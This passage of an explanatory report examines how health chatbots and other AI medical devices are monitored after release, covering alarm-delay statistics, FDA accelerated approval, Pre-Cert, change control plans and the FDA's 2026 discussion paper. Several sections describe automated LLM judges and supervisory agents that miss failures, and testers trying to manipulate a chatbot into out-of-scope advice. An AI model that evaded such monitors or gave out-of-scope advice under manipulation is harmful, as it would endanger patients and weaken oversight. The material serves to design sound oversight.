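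The calculation assumes that she has exactly £1 when the rate rises, but she loses money on normal days, about 0.31 a day on the logarithmic scale. After 100 normal days, she would need about 80 extra days to get back to where she started. Monitoring teams can avoid this with a cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, which never lets the total fall below its starting value. A false alarm will eventually come, though with this threshold the average wait for one is at least 1,000 days. Ramdas and colleagues also give the shortest delay that any method with so few false alarms can achieve, which for this example is again about 18 days. A better test would therefore hardly help, and to detect the rise sooner the operator has to see more of the failures.

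If clinicians read a random 1% of conversations, they see on average one failure every 100 days before the update and one every 50 days after it. The daily gain falls to 0.0039, and the alarm takes about 1,800 days, or nearly five years. An automated detector that randomly misses half the failures doubles any of these delays.

| What the monitoring team counts | Average daily count before and after | Days to alarm | Serious failures by then |
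|---|---|---|---|
| Every failure | 1 → 2 | 18 | 36 |
| Half the failures, each confirmed by a clinician | 0.5 → 1 | 36 | 72 |
| Half the failures, mixed with 10 false flags a day | 10.5 → 11 | 590 | 1,200 |
| Failures in a random 1% of conversations | 0.01 → 0.02 | 1,800 | 3,600 |
| Half the failures in that 1% | 0.005 → 0.01 | 3,600 | 7,200 |

False flags matter as much as misses. A detector that wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 1,000 produces about ten false flags a day, which make the extra true flags from a fault hard to notice. If clinicians read the flagged conversations and count only the real failures, the delay in finding the fault drops from 590 days to 36. They would read about 11 conversations a day, instead of the 100 in the random sample, and find the fault 50 times sooner.

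This works only if the detector still catches half the failures after the update. If the update introduces a kind of failure that the detector never catches, the alarm won't sound, and only a random sample of unflagged conversations can reveal the failure. Many operators would use a second language model as the detector. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of such systems, warns that unsafe answers they miss may pass without human review. It suggests starting with lower-risk work, in which the model picks out conversations for clinicians to read. The delay depends directly on the miss rate, so an operator also has to measure that rate, as the team behind a Parkinson's disease chatbot did.

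More traffic brings the alarm sooner but doesn't reduce the number of people harmed before it sounds. A service ten times as large would detect the same doubling in about two days, after the same 36 or so failures. Lowering the threshold from 1,000 to 20 would cut the original detection time from 18 days to 8, but the guaranteed average wait for a false alarm would fall to 20 days. With a much larger jump, from one failure a day to ten, the alarm would usually sound within two days, although the 1% sample would still need almost four months.

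### Outcomes that nobody records

Sequential tests are suited to monitoring deaths after surgery because hospitals record these deaths. *Evaluation of an automated safety surveillance system* applied a sequential test to 23,020 admissions for heart bypass surgery in Massachusetts, with an alarm set to go off if the odds of death within 30 days doubled. The test flagged six instances in which a hospital's mortality for the year was too high, while the state's own reports listed five.

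Monitors can't detect a problem if the relevant records never reach them. Harold Shipman, an English family doctor, murdered at least 215 patients before his arrest in 1998. *Shipman's statistical legacy* (Spiegelhalter and Best, 2004) reports that a CUSUM chart of his patients' deaths could in theory have raised the alarm by the end of 1985, but nobody had data on the death rates of individual doctors. *Risk-adjusted sequential probability ratio tests* (Spiegelhalter, Grigg and colleagues, 2003) puts the theoretical date at 1985 or 1997, depending on the data source and the comparison group. When researchers later ran charts for 1,009 doctors, 12 crossed the threshold, including Shipman. The other 11 had many patients in care homes, which probably explained their figures. Such an alarm is a reason to investigate, and an operator who treated every one as proof would shut down many sound services.

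The operator of a health chatbot usually has less information about what happens to its users. Brodeur and colleagues could compare AMIE's suggestions with each patient's medical record eight weeks later because everyone in the study was a patient at the clinic. If a chatbot tells an anonymous user to rest and the user then has a stroke, the company may never find out.

Reports to the FDA already have this problem. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, found 943 adverse event reports from 2010 to 2023 linked to 823 AI devices. Fewer than five devices accounted for over 98% of the reports. The date of the event was missing from 32% of the reports and the location from all of them. In some cases, the maker of a glucose monitor sold directly to consumers tried to follow up, but the user refused to help or never replied. Since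 the database doesn't record how often people use each device, nobody can calculate a failure rate from the reports. A device with no reports may be safe, or its users may not have reported anything.

Even in a hospital, staff can wait weeks to learn whether an AI system's prediction was right. Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four predictive systems for 18 to 24 months, and the wait ranged from one day to eight weeks. The performance of all four systems declined, although nobody changed the models. In a system that predicted which inpatients would deteriorate, the risk percentages became unreliable in the first six months, while the ranking of patients by risk stayed nearly as good as before. Missing and late input data gave an earlier warning. A chatbot operator could watch similar signals, such as the share of conversations that end in a referral, but a change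 in that share would not show whether patients were worse off.

Correct predictions can also look like errors when doctors act on them. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* gives the example of a model that predicts HIV infection so that doctors can offer preventive drugs. If the drugs work, the patient never becomes infected and the prediction looks like a false alarm. Withholding the model's output for randomly chosen patients would solve this statistical problem but could put those patients at risk.

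Only 9% of FDA-registered AI healthcare tools had a plan for surveillance after release, according to a review cited by Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* reports that monitoring in radiology often consists of informal feedback, retrospective audits and adverse event reports. Dolin and colleagues leave language models out of their proposal because monitoring even simpler predictive tools is still an unsolved problem.

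### Failures that come together, and models that change

Both the rule of three and the 18-day alarm assume that conversations fail independently of one another, which is doubtful for a chatbot because everyone talks to the same model. If it has learned something false about a drug, it may repeat the error to everyone who asks. Suppose the 30,000 clean conversations came from 3,000 people with ten each, and that a person's conversations all go well or all go badly. The sample then counts as only 3,000 independent cases, and the bound rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000.

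Clustered failures can also cause false alarms. If ten members of a patient forum ask the chatbot the same question on the same day and all get the same dangerous answer, the sceptic's money grows 377-fold that day. Under the Poisson model, which assumes that failures are independent, the chance of ten or more failures in a day is about 1 in 9 million. Those ten people need help and the fault needs fixing, but the failure rate may not have doubled, and the promised limit on false alarms no longer holds.

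*When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (2026) tested detectors with a formal guarantee against frequent false alarms on streams of real forecasts outside medicine. The detectors went off in all 135 runs, at every threshold tested, because the data did not satisfy the guarantee's assumptions. The automatic response to the alarms caused the damage. The paper recommends first running such a system on clean data and counting the alarms. For a chatbot, that would mean running the detector on past conversations that clinicians have already checked before letting its alarms restrict the service.

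Only conversations since the last model update are direct evidence about the current version. If 20,000 of the 30,000 clean conversations took place before an update, only the last 10,000 count, and the bound rises to 3 in 10,000. Clinicians who read 100 conversations a day need 300 days to get through 30,000, and the developer may well have replaced the model by then. Levy and Perl would require a new certificate after every material update. They add that a certificate stops being valid if conditions move away from those in the test, even when the model stays the same.

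Averages can also conceal a fault that affects only some users. If Spanish speakers account for 5% of conversations and failures double only among them, the total rises from 1 to 1.05 failures a day, which hardly anyone would notice. Even if staff monitor these conversations separately and see every failure, detecting the change takes about a year. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (2025) proposes pooling evidence by capability, such as translation or summarising, across all the tasks that use it. If twenty hospital tools shared a weakness in translation, the pooled evidence would show it sooner than evidence from any one of them. If only one tool had the fault, pooling would delay detection because data from the other nineteen would dilute the evidence.

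### Which harms can wait for an alarm

Monitoring is much better at catching common faults. Suppose 1% of a chatbot's answers include an invented fact, and an update raises the share to 2%. Clinicians who read 100 of the 10,000 daily conversations would then see an average of two such answers a day instead of one, and their alarm would take the same 18 days to sound. In that time, about 3,600 people would receive an answer with an invented fact. That may be tolerable for a wrong clinic address or a muddled explanation that a nurse can correct, but not for a wrong dose.

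Sampling therefore suits faults that are frequent, visible in the text of the conversation, and mild or reversible. For serious failures that occur about once a day, reviewers need to read every conversation, and even then dozens of people may be harmed before there are enough cases to draw a conclusion. A staged release helps mainly because a small team can read everything that 200 patients write.

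A service of this size would need about 1,800 days to detect a doubling in the rate of a failure that happens once in a million conversations, even if every failure were caught. When a single failure could kill, nobody should wait for a statistical alarm. The invented hospital acted on one missed blood clot, and a real one should do the same, but it can only act after a first patient has been harmed or narrowly escaped harm and somebody has noticed.

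Unlike a monitoring team, testers working before release can choose their cases. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 involves an emergency, and a regulator wants evidence that the chatbot misses fewer than one emergency in 1,000. That takes 3,000 emergencies without a miss. Collecting them from live use would take three million conversations, or 300 days at 10,000 a day, and every miss would endanger a real patient. Testers could stage all 3,000 beforehand. They would need real people, not simulated patients, to describe the symptoms, which would be expensive but possible.

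Some dangers are too rare for even a test of that size to detect, so makers have to guard against them through design. UpDoc's makers did this by having a fixed algorithm set the insulin dose. A general health chatbot has no clinician's plan to calculate a dose from, so its maker would have to block dosing advice altogether. The maker would also have to build a route to human help for overdoses and suicidal crises, and test both safeguards before any patient uses the chatbot.

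## Earlier experience: conditional approval of medicines and the FDA's software programmes

In August 2026, the FDA asked whether to accept more uncertainty about generative AI devices at the start in return for stronger monitoring later. It has taken this approach with some medicines since 1992, letting companies sell them on early evidence if they finish the research afterwards. Companies have often finished that research late, and drugs that failed in it have stayed on sale for years. With software, the agency has tried assessing the company behind a product and agreeing future updates in advance.

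### Selling a medicine before the proof is complete

Accelerated approval dates from the HIV/AIDS crisis, when people were dying while they waited for full trials. A company with a drug for a serious condition can win approval by showing an effect on a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that the FDA considers "reasonably likely" to predict a real benefit. For a cancer drug, this is usually the share of patients whose tumours shrink. The company must then run a confirmatory trial, ideally one that shows patients live longer or feel better. The FDA converts the approval to a regular one if the trial succeeds, and can withdraw it if the trial fails or the company never completes it.

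The early evidence is often limited. Du, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials*, counted 230 accelerated approvals of cancer drugs up to August 2025. For 161 of them, the main evidence came from a trial with no comparison group, because every patient took the drug.

The European Union has offered conditional marketing authorisation since 2006. A medicine can qualify if it is for a life-threatening or seriously debilitating disease, a rare disease or a public health emergency. Its benefits must outweigh its risks on the evidence so far, and the company must be likely to supply the missing data in good time, according to *Balancing ethical norms and duties for the introduction of new medicines*. Regulators had granted 89 of these authorisations by the end of 2023. Each one lasts a year, and the company must keep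 renewing it until the data are complete, according to *Surrogate Biomarkers in Gene Therapy for Orphan Diseases*. American accelerated approvals have no expiry date.

Both systems exist because delays in approval can also cause deaths. The American pathway brought early HIV drugs and the leukaemia drug imatinib to patients sooner. Merck credits it with making its cancer drug Keytruda available about three years earlier, according to *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond, 2026), a paper from a US institute that assesses the value of medicines.

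### How often the evidence arrived

In 2022, auditors at the US health department examined all 278 drug applications that the FDA's drug centre had granted accelerated approval by the end of 2021. Confirmatory trials were incomplete for 104 of them, and 35 of the 104 had at least one trial past its original completion date, four of them by between five and nearly 12 years. HHS OIG's *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* estimates that the public insurers Medicare and Medicaid spent more than $18 billion from 2018 to 2021 on the drugs with overdue trials.

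Most accelerated approvals in recent years have been for cancer drugs, and researchers have followed those most closely. Tibau, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines*, traced 166 uses of cancer drugs that the FDA gave accelerated approval between 1992 and 2022. By August 2024 the agency had converted 61% to regular approval and withdrawn 18%, and the rest were still undecided.

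Only 34 of the 102 converted uses had a confirmatory trial that showed a survival benefit. Those 34 were about one in five of all the uses approved. Some of the others may still be worth having. Quality of life improved in 14 of the 35 trials that reported it, and a trial can miss a survival benefit if patients in the comparison group switch to the new drug when their cancer grows. But in more than half of accelerated approvals, companies confirmed the benefit with another surrogate endpoint, according to research cited in *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025). These approvals formally met the condition, but it was still unclear whether the drugs helped patients live longer or better.

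Drugs that failed stayed on sale for the use they had failed in for a median of 3.8 years, and a quarter of them for more than seven and a half. *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval* (2025), from the same research group, examined why 31 uses were withdrawn. Twelve had shown no benefit, 10 raised concerns about safety or efficacy, and nine had no confirmatory data.

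The two studies also show how much depends on when the confirmatory trial begins:

| Confirmatory trial when the FDA approved the drug | Median years to regular approval | Median years to withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| Under way | 2.8 | 3.8 |
| Not yet started | 5.6 | 7.3 |

An early start may not explain the whole difference, because companies with a promising drug have more reason to hurry. Drugs that turned out to extend survival reached regular approval after a median of 2.2 years, compared with 3.7 years for the others. Tibau and colleagues therefore advise doctors and patients to treat a late trial as a warning sign.

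Naci and colleagues estimated that about 179,000 older Americans on Medicare took a cancer drug for a use with accelerated approval between 2012 and 2020, and that 17% of them took it for a use that was later withdrawn. Early access added an estimated 76,000 years of life, but three approvals, one for melanoma and two for lung cancer, accounted for 68% of the gain. A regulator can't know in advance which approvals will matter most, so the case for approving early depends on quickly withdrawing the ones that fail.

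European regulators have had similar trouble. *Approval of Cancer Drugs With Uncertain Therapeutic Value* tracked, through December 2018, whether companies met their post-approval clinical obligations for cancer drugs. In Europe, companies had met all their obligations for half of the approved uses, but on time for only one. For the other half, all the remaining work was behind schedule. In the United States, companies had met all their obligations for 13 of 17 uses, five of them on time.

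That comparison includes regular approvals with follow-up duties, which had longer delays. In Europe, the median delay was 29 months for regular approvals and six for conditional ones. Making permission depend on the evidence seems to help, although the samples are small. The American figures also make companies look somewhat more punctual than they were, because the FDA counted an obligation as met on time when it had released the company from it.

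The FDA's own count is more favourable, judging by the title of *FDA finds most postmarketing requirements commitments progressing on schedule*, published by RAPS, a professional society for people who work in regulation. But that count mixes confirmatory trials with many other kinds of study, and an overall figure can hide serious cases. In 2021 the FDA approved Tavneos, a drug for rare autoimmune diseases, over the objections of some of its own experts and ordered a safety study of 300 patients. *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years* (Hilzenrath, 2026) reports that the company had enrolled 21 by autumn 2025. Meanwhile the FDA had identified dozens of cases of liver damage possibly or probably linked to the drug, and liver damage was one of the risks the study was supposed to measure.

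### The powers Congress added in 2022

Before 2022, a company could get approval first and organise the confirmatory trial later. By then it was often hard to find volunteers, since patients who can get a drug on prescription have little reason to risk being assigned to the comparison group. A company could also keep selling a drug while it fought a withdrawal. Genentech's appeal over the use of Avastin for breast cancer took 11 months, and the maker of Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, fought withdrawal for 30 months.

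Follow-up rules cannot fully make up for a weak initial approval decision. A controversy over Aduhelm, an Alzheimer's drug, pushed Congress to act. The FDA's advisers voted against regular approval, but in June 2021 the agency gave the drug accelerated approval instead, and three advisers resigned. HHS OIG's *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns* later reviewed 24 accelerated approvals and raised concerns about three, all of which the FDA had granted despite doubts among its own reviewers or advisers.

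Under the Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act of 2022, the FDA can require a confirmatory trial to be under way when it approves the drug. Companies must report on progress every 180 days instead of once a year, and the agency can withdraw approval through a faster procedure. It first used that procedure in a contested case against Pepaxto, a drug for multiple myeloma, which left the market seven months after the FDA proposed withdrawal.

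It is hard to tell how much of the recent improvement is due to the Act. Kaltenboeck and colleagues report that the FDA withdrew six cancer approvals between 1999 and 2021 and 25 afterwards, but the agency had begun this round of withdrawals before Congress passed the law. They also report that the average time to withdrawal fell from 9.5 years for 1992–2013 to 3.2 years for 2014–2024. If those periods refer to the year of approval, part of the fall is an artefact, because a drug approved in 2020 cannot yet have taken nine years to be withdrawn.

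The FDA has also made exceptions. In September 2025 it gave accelerated approval to Forzinity, a drug for a genetic disorder that affects fewer than 150 people in the United States, although the confirmatory trial was not due to start enrolling until early 2026. The company had planned to pay for the trial by selling a voucher it would receive with the approval. Refusing approval until the trial was under way would have kept the drug from patients with few other options, and might have left the trial without funding.

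Public pressure can still override a decision to stop. After several patients died following treatment with Elevidys, a gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, the FDA demanded that the maker halt shipments. Parents campaigned to get the treatment back, and the agency relented for patients who could still walk. Even an uncontested withdrawal can be slow. On 30 September 2026 the FDA withdrew a lung cancer use of Zepzelca that it had approved in 2020, after a trial failed to show that patients lived longer (Attobrah, 2026, *FDA Withdraws Zepzelca Approval for Previously Treated Small Cell Lung Cancer*). The drug stays on sale for another use in the same disease.

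### Assessing the company instead of the app

The FDA's Software Precertification pilot, or Pre-Cert, applied the idea of a lighter first review to medical software. Developers update software often, and the agency doubted that a device law from 1976 suited products that change so frequently. In 2017 it proposed to examine the company before its products. A firm with a strong record of building and maintaining safe software would get a shorter review of each product, or none for some low-risk ones, and would then share data on how its products performed in use.

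The nine participants were Apple, Fitbit, Johnson & Johnson, Pear Therapeutics, Phosphorus, Roche, Samsung, Tidepool and Verily. There were only nine because a federal paperwork law requires an agency to get approval from the White House budget office before it asks ten or more organisations the same questions.

FDA staff visited companies, interviewed their engineers and clinicians, and collected 250 measures of performance, such as complaints, software defects and how often a company had to reverse an update. For a few products, they also assembled a mock application that combined the company appraisal with a short product review, and compared it with the full review. The full review still decided whether the product could go on sale, so no company received a lighter review.

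The pilot ended in September 2022. In its closing report, *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022), the FDA called the approach impractical under existing law. The agency couldn't make participants supply data beyond what the law already required. They volunteered a good deal, but in such different forms that the FDA struggled to develop a consistent method from it. The agency had also begun the appraisals without fixed criteria, to stay flexible, and the results were too vague to support a regulatory decision.

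The other problem was legal. The FDA had limited the pilot to De Novo requests, the route for new kinds of low- or moderate-risk device, and few suitable products came forward. Any special conditions the FDA set for a participant's product would also have applied to every later device claiming equivalence, including those from companies it had never appraised. The agency concluded that it needed new legislation. An observer quoted in RAPS's *FDA acknowledges shortcomings of pre cert pilot* thought the agency clearly wanted more power to demand data after release. The later TEMPO pilot relies on enforcement discretion instead.

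Even with better data, appraising the company would not have been enough. The FDA found that an appraisal could not replace a review of clinical performance and cybersecurity for all moderate-risk devices. A company may have excellent procedures and still misjudge how patients will use a particular product. It may also go out of business and be unable to do the monitoring. Pear, which sold prescription apps for addiction and insomnia, filed for bankruptcy in April 2023, seven months after the pilot ended.

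### Agreeing changes in advance

Congress amended device law in December 2022, in the same act that reformed accelerated approval, but the change was narrower than what the FDA had explored in Pre-Cert. The FDA can now approve a predetermined change control plan together with a device. The manufacturer can then make changes covered by the plan without filing a new application, as long as it follows the plan.

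The FDA asks makers of AI devices for a three-part plan. The description of modifications lists the specific changes planned. For each change, the modification protocol sets out the data the maker will use, how it will retrain the model, the tests the new version must pass and how users will receive the update. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together. The device's intended use must stay the same.

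Suppose an algorithm detects collapsed lungs on chest X-rays of adults, and its plan allows the maker to retrain it on images from more hospitals. Before releasing a new version, the maker must test it and the old one on 1,000 X-rays not used to develop either version, 400 of which show a collapsed lung. The new version must find more of the 400 than the old one and raise no more than 60 false alarms on the other 600. It must also do at least as well as the old version on images from portable machines, which hospitals use for patients too ill to move.

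The old version finds 360 of the 400 collapsed lungs. The retrained one finds 376 and raises 51 false alarms, so it passes both of those tests. But on the 100 of those 400 images that came from portable machines, it finds only 82 collapsed lungs, compared with 88 for the old version, so the maker can't release it. Hospitals keep using the old version while the maker gathers more portable images, retrains the algorithm and tests it on fresh X-rays. If the next version passes, hospitals can have it without another FDA review. The maker would still need a new application to extend the algorithm to children.

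Only a minority of the AI devices that the FDA authorised in 2025 came with such a plan. To include one in its application, a maker has to know what it will want to change and commit to a test that it might later fail. A plan may not be worth the effort for a model the maker never intends to retrain.

A plan suits the X-ray algorithm because its maker decides when to change it and testers can mark each answer right or wrong. A chatbot maker that licenses its foundation model has neither advantage. It can write a plan for the parts it controls, such as the chatbot's instructions or its library of medical documents, but it can't describe the next version of the foundation model. That version may handle chest pain better but get worse at something nobody thought to test.

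The maker could pay for access to a fixed version and test each successor before switching, but only until the developer retires the old version. When the retrained X-ray algorithm failed, hospitals kept the one they had. If a chatbot's new model failed its tests and the old one had been retired, the maker would have to switch to the failed model, find another supplier or close the service. A plan for a chatbot would therefore need a contract with the developer that guarantees notice of changes and keeps the old version available long enough to test its replacement.

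### Making a condition stick

The record with medicines suggests that a regulator has the most leverage before approval, because afterwards the company has revenue to protect and patients have come to rely on the product. The regulator should therefore require, before approving a product, that the follow-up study has begun and has a completion date and the money to finish. Experience with Pre-Cert suggests a further requirement, that companies have a legal duty to hand over specified data in a common format.

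It also matters what happens if nobody acts. In the American system, a drug stays on sale until the FDA acts against it. *Comparison of the new Japanese legislation for expedited approval of regenerative medicine* describes a different rule for treatments such as cell therapies. In Japan, their conditional approval lapses automatically if the company can't obtain standard approval within the time allowed, so the company has to justify staying on the market. But an expiry date doesn't guarantee prompt evidence. European conditional authorisations expire every year, and companies still finish their studies late, because regulators can renew an authorisation while the work is outstanding.

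The case for conditional approval is weaker for chatbots. Regulators reserve it mostly for serious diseases with few treatments, where a patient may reasonably accept an unproven drug. Most people who ask a chatbot about a rash or a headache can get help elsewhere, though the case is stronger for those who cannot get care at all.

Chatbot makers also lack a trustworthy surrogate endpoint. In the Oxford trial, scores on medical exam questions, the obvious candidate, poorly predicted how well people did with a model. A regulator that accepted these scores as early evidence would be repeating the mistake it has made with some cancer drugs, with less excuse because the trial's results are already known.

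In other respects a chatbot is easier to regulate than a drug. Its maker can record every conversation, enrol thousands of people in a trial within days and change or switch off the service for everyone at once. A drug recall can't undo doses that patients have already taken. But a doctor prescribes the drug and may notice that something is wrong, whereas someone using a chatbot at home may have no clinician involved.

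The hardest difference to overcome is that chatbots change faster than drugs. At the end of a three-year confirmatory trial, doctors are still prescribing the drug that was tested, but a chatbot will probably be running on a different model. To give a chatbot conditional authorisation, a regulator would have to demand results within months or make the company keep the tested version in service until the results were in.

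## The FDA's 2026 discussion paper on generative AI devices

The FDA has not offered chatbot makers a conditional authorisation of this kind. The closest it has come is a 30-page discussion paper, dated 18 August 2026, that contains 26 questions. The agency took comments on the paper until 19 October.

The paper grew out of the work of the Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts. At its first meeting, in November 2024, the committee discussed how to regulate generative devices from design to everyday use. Members disagreed about who should be responsible for the devices. RAPS reported that some named the manufacturers or the health systems that deploy them, and some doubted that the FDA should be involved at all, because it does not regulate the practice of medicine. According to MedTech Dive, patients wanted to know when AI was used in their care.

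The second meeting, in November 2025, covered generative devices for mental health. The FDA acknowledged that procedures designed for static products were hard to apply to products that change quickly. By then it had authorised more than 1,200 AI devices, none for a mental health condition, according to an account on the legal site Mondaq.

Covington reports that many companies expected draft guidance next. The FDA instead published a paper "for discussion purposes only", which sets no policy and does not specify what evidence makers should include in an application.

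### Two scales of risk

The FDA is considering judging each function of a device on two scales. The first measures how independently the software acts and has four levels. At the lowest level, the software gives non-directive information, such as a score for someone's risk of heart disease. At the second, it gives action-directing information, such as advice to seek emergency care. At the third, it takes action under a clinician's supervision, and at the fourth it acts autonomously. The second scale measures the harm that could follow if someone relies on a wrong output, from limited to severe.

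Innolitics, a consultancy that prepares companies' FDA applications, relays the agency's examples of low and high risk in *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy is low risk. Advising someone with chest pain whether to go to hospital and advising on insulin adjustments are both high risk, even though the software only supplies information. Autonomously prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed strep infection is lower risk than autonomously ordering clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

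By these criteria, three invented chatbots would probably fall as follows:

| What the chatbot does | Activity | Harm if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Explains what a cholesterol result means | Non-directive | Usually limited |
| Tells people with chest pain whether to go to hospital | Action-directing | Severe |
| Renews prescriptions without a clinician's approval | Fully autonomous | Limited for a hay fever tablet, severe for a blood thinner |

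The cholesterol chatbot, like the herb-and-drug app, may start to direct treatment partway through a conversation. The FDA therefore wants to assess realistic conversations from start to finish, and it would not consider an answer less directive just because the chatbot added "talk to your doctor". The chest-pain chatbot could not pass by sending everyone to hospital, because the agency counts needless referrals as a harm.

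The FDA is also considering whether to rate a function as riskier when it is meant for patients rather than clinicians, since patients are less able to judge an answer. According to Arnold & Porter, the agency raises a similar question about generalist doctors who use a tool in a specialist's field.

A maker could place its chatbot correctly on both scales and still not know what to do next. Covington points out that the FDA has not said how much evidence it would expect for each part of the grid, or how the grid relates to Classes I, II and III. The FDA also has not said which generative products count as medical devices. That last gap matters most for chatbots used at home, because the grid does not apply to products the FDA does not oversee.

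### Testing a chatbot like a trainee doctor

The FDA is considering an approach to generative AI devices "inspired, at a high level, by how human clinicians are evaluated and credentialed", as quoted in RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*. Doctors pass examinations, practise under supervision and then work alone, subject to further checks, without being tested on every case they will meet. The agency calls its approach competency-based evaluation, and it would have two parts before a device is released.

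The first, benchmarking, means running the finished device through large numbers of test cases without patients. Innolitics list ten areas that the FDA might test:

- Safety covers recognising emergencies, staying within the device's intended scope and admitting uncertainty.
- Clinical proficiency covers medical knowledge, gathering information, calculation and communication.
- Generalisability covers consistency when testers repeat or reword a question, and performance across different groups of people.
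- The tenth area applies only to agentic systems, which plan and carry out tasks in several steps.

Some of these tests would be demanding. To test how a chatbot handles emergencies, testers would measure how long it takes to escalate as a patient's condition worsens during the conversation. To test whether it stays within scope, they would try to manipulate it into giving advice it should not give, and would also mark it down for refusing questions it should answer.

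According to a summary by the law firm Hall Render, *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), device makers would have to set the methods, scoring rules and pass marks in advance. Judges, including language models used as judges, would have to be independent of both the device maker and the foundation model's developer. The FDA is wary of public benchmarks because the questions may have been in a model's training data and may not represent real patients.

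The second part is clinical confirmation, for which the FDA describes five methods, from the least to the most demanding. Each has a different weakness when the product is a chatbot that talks to patients:

| Method | What testers do | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Retrospective evaluation | Run the device on past patients' data | How patients would have answered its questions |
| Shadow deployment | Run it during live care but keep its outputs from affecting that care | How patients would act on its advice |
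| Standardised patients | Have trained actors describe symptoms to it | The patchy accounts that untrained people give |
| Clinician adjudication | Have clinicians judge its work on real cases | Whether patients understood the advice |
| Prospective study | Follow people as they use it | Faults too rare for a study of that size |

Much of the failure in the Oxford trial arose in the exchange between user and chatbot, and only a prospective study tests that exchange under real conditions. The FDA says it might not need one in every case, which is reasonable for a tool that drafts notes for a doctor to check. But the Oxford result is a strong argument for requiring a prospective study of any chatbot that tells the public whether to seek emergency care.

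For the many medical questions that have no single correct answer, the FDA suggests comparing the device with the consensus of a panel of clinicians or with "a median clinician in practice". DHInsights says it is unclear how such a standard would fit with legal liability. A chatbot with the same average error rate as a median doctor could also do much more damage on a bad day, because its failures can cluster.

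### Less evidence before release, more monitoring after

The competency tests would still leave gaps. The FDA is considering whether to "accept greater premarket uncertainty" about a device's benefits and risks by relying more on monitoring, and it names three forms of monitoring.

In periodic re-benchmarking, the maker reruns the original tests and compares the results with the original pass marks. This is fast and puts no patient at risk. Innolitics proposed a nightly version to the advisory committee in 2024, in which a language model would write test cases resembling each hospital's own data. A nightly run might have caught the model swap at the invented hip-replacement service before the patient with the clot wrote in. But even if 1,000 test cases resemble real conversations, they have only about a 10% chance of exposing a fault that affects one conversation in 10,000. Rerunning the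 same cases barely improves those odds, and it cannot show that the patients have changed.

In sampled review, independent clinicians read real conversations, so the review covers problems the benchmark's writers did not anticipate. If the random sample is small, though, finding a rare fault can take years.

The third form, drift detection, can give an early warning but does not show whether patients are worse off. The FDA also asks whether "machine-based supervisory agents" could do some of the monitoring. These agents could read every conversation, which no affordable team of clinicians could do, but they would miss some failures.

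Change control is meant to keep the original evidence relevant. A maker might only have to record some changes in its quality system, while others would need the FDA's authorisation first. A predetermined change control plan would fall between these two options. The agency has not decided which changes would fall under each option.

The danger this trade creates depends on the details of the monitoring. Suppose the FDA would normally want evidence that a chatbot misses fewer than one emergency in 1,000, which takes 3,000 staged emergencies without a miss. Instead, it agrees to accept 300 and let real use supply the other 2,700. After 300 staged emergencies without a miss, the true miss rate could still be as high as 1 in 100. If ten of the chatbot's 10,000 daily conversations are emergencies, the other 2,700 will take 270 days to arrive, and at a miss rate of 1 in 100 the chatbot would miss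 about 27 of them.

If clinicians check every emergency, they can expect to see the first miss after about ten days, and they can restrict the service at once. If they read a random 1% of conversations, they will wait about 1,000 days on average to see a miss, and by then the chatbot will have missed about 100 emergencies. Checking every emergency is difficult because somebody has to find the ones the chatbot failed to recognise.

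Innolitics argues strongly for the trade. A study before release covers one version of a device and one group of patients, and the company has to pay for it before earning anything, so some companies could go bankrupt first. Monitoring follows the device as it changes and finds faults that nobody predicted, and Innolitics expects any serious manufacturer to do it anyway. The firm has an interest because it sells this kind of work, but it is right that evidence from a single test soon goes out of date.

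The assumption about serious manufacturers is the weak point. Few makers of AI healthcare tools have had surveillance plans, and drug companies often finished even compulsory trials late. If the FDA lowers the initial standard, it should also set in advance how many conversations clinicians will check, what result will lead to restrictions on the chatbot, and who will impose them. Otherwise, it would accept less evidence with only a plan to make up for it.

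The trade is easiest to defend for functions whose mistakes are mild and easy to spot. A chatbot that explains cholesterol results could reasonably start with a smaller test and a good sampling scheme, but one that handles chest pain should first be tested on the 3,000 staged emergencies and then monitored as well. The FDA's grid could support that distinction if the agency attached evidence requirements to it.

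### A confidential file on the model underneath

Device makers often know little about the foundation models they license, so the FDA proposes a Foundation Model Device Master File. A model's developer would voluntarily give the FDA confidential information about the model. With the developer's permission, makers of many different devices could then refer to the same file in their applications.

The information might include the model's architecture, the origins of its training data, known failures in health care, test results for different groups of people, the availability of audit logs and a commitment to announce updates. Filing would not authorise the model for any medical use (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026), and each device maker would still have to prove its product safe and effective.

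Such a file would help the FDA's reviewers more than the device maker, who might never see the confidential parts and so couldn't design around a weakness disclosed only there. The commitment to announce updates would be more useful to the maker, who would then know when to rerun its tests. The maker would still need a contract that kept the old version available. The FDA also asks about contracts with developers and about technical controls that could detect an update.

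The larger problem is getting developers to take part. The FDA refers to their "limited incentive to disclose" and asks what would make a voluntary file useful. Innolitics thinks developers might use the files to attract medical customers. That could persuade a developer that wants this market, but medical devices may bring in too little money to interest a company with hundreds of millions of other users. The FDA could create a stronger incentive by requiring more testing of any device whose underlying model has no file.

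### What the commenters wanted

The FDA received more than 500 comments, and RAPS's *GenAI* describes their advice as widely varied. Many of the disagreements had already appeared in 2025, when the agency consulted on how to monitor AI devices in real use.

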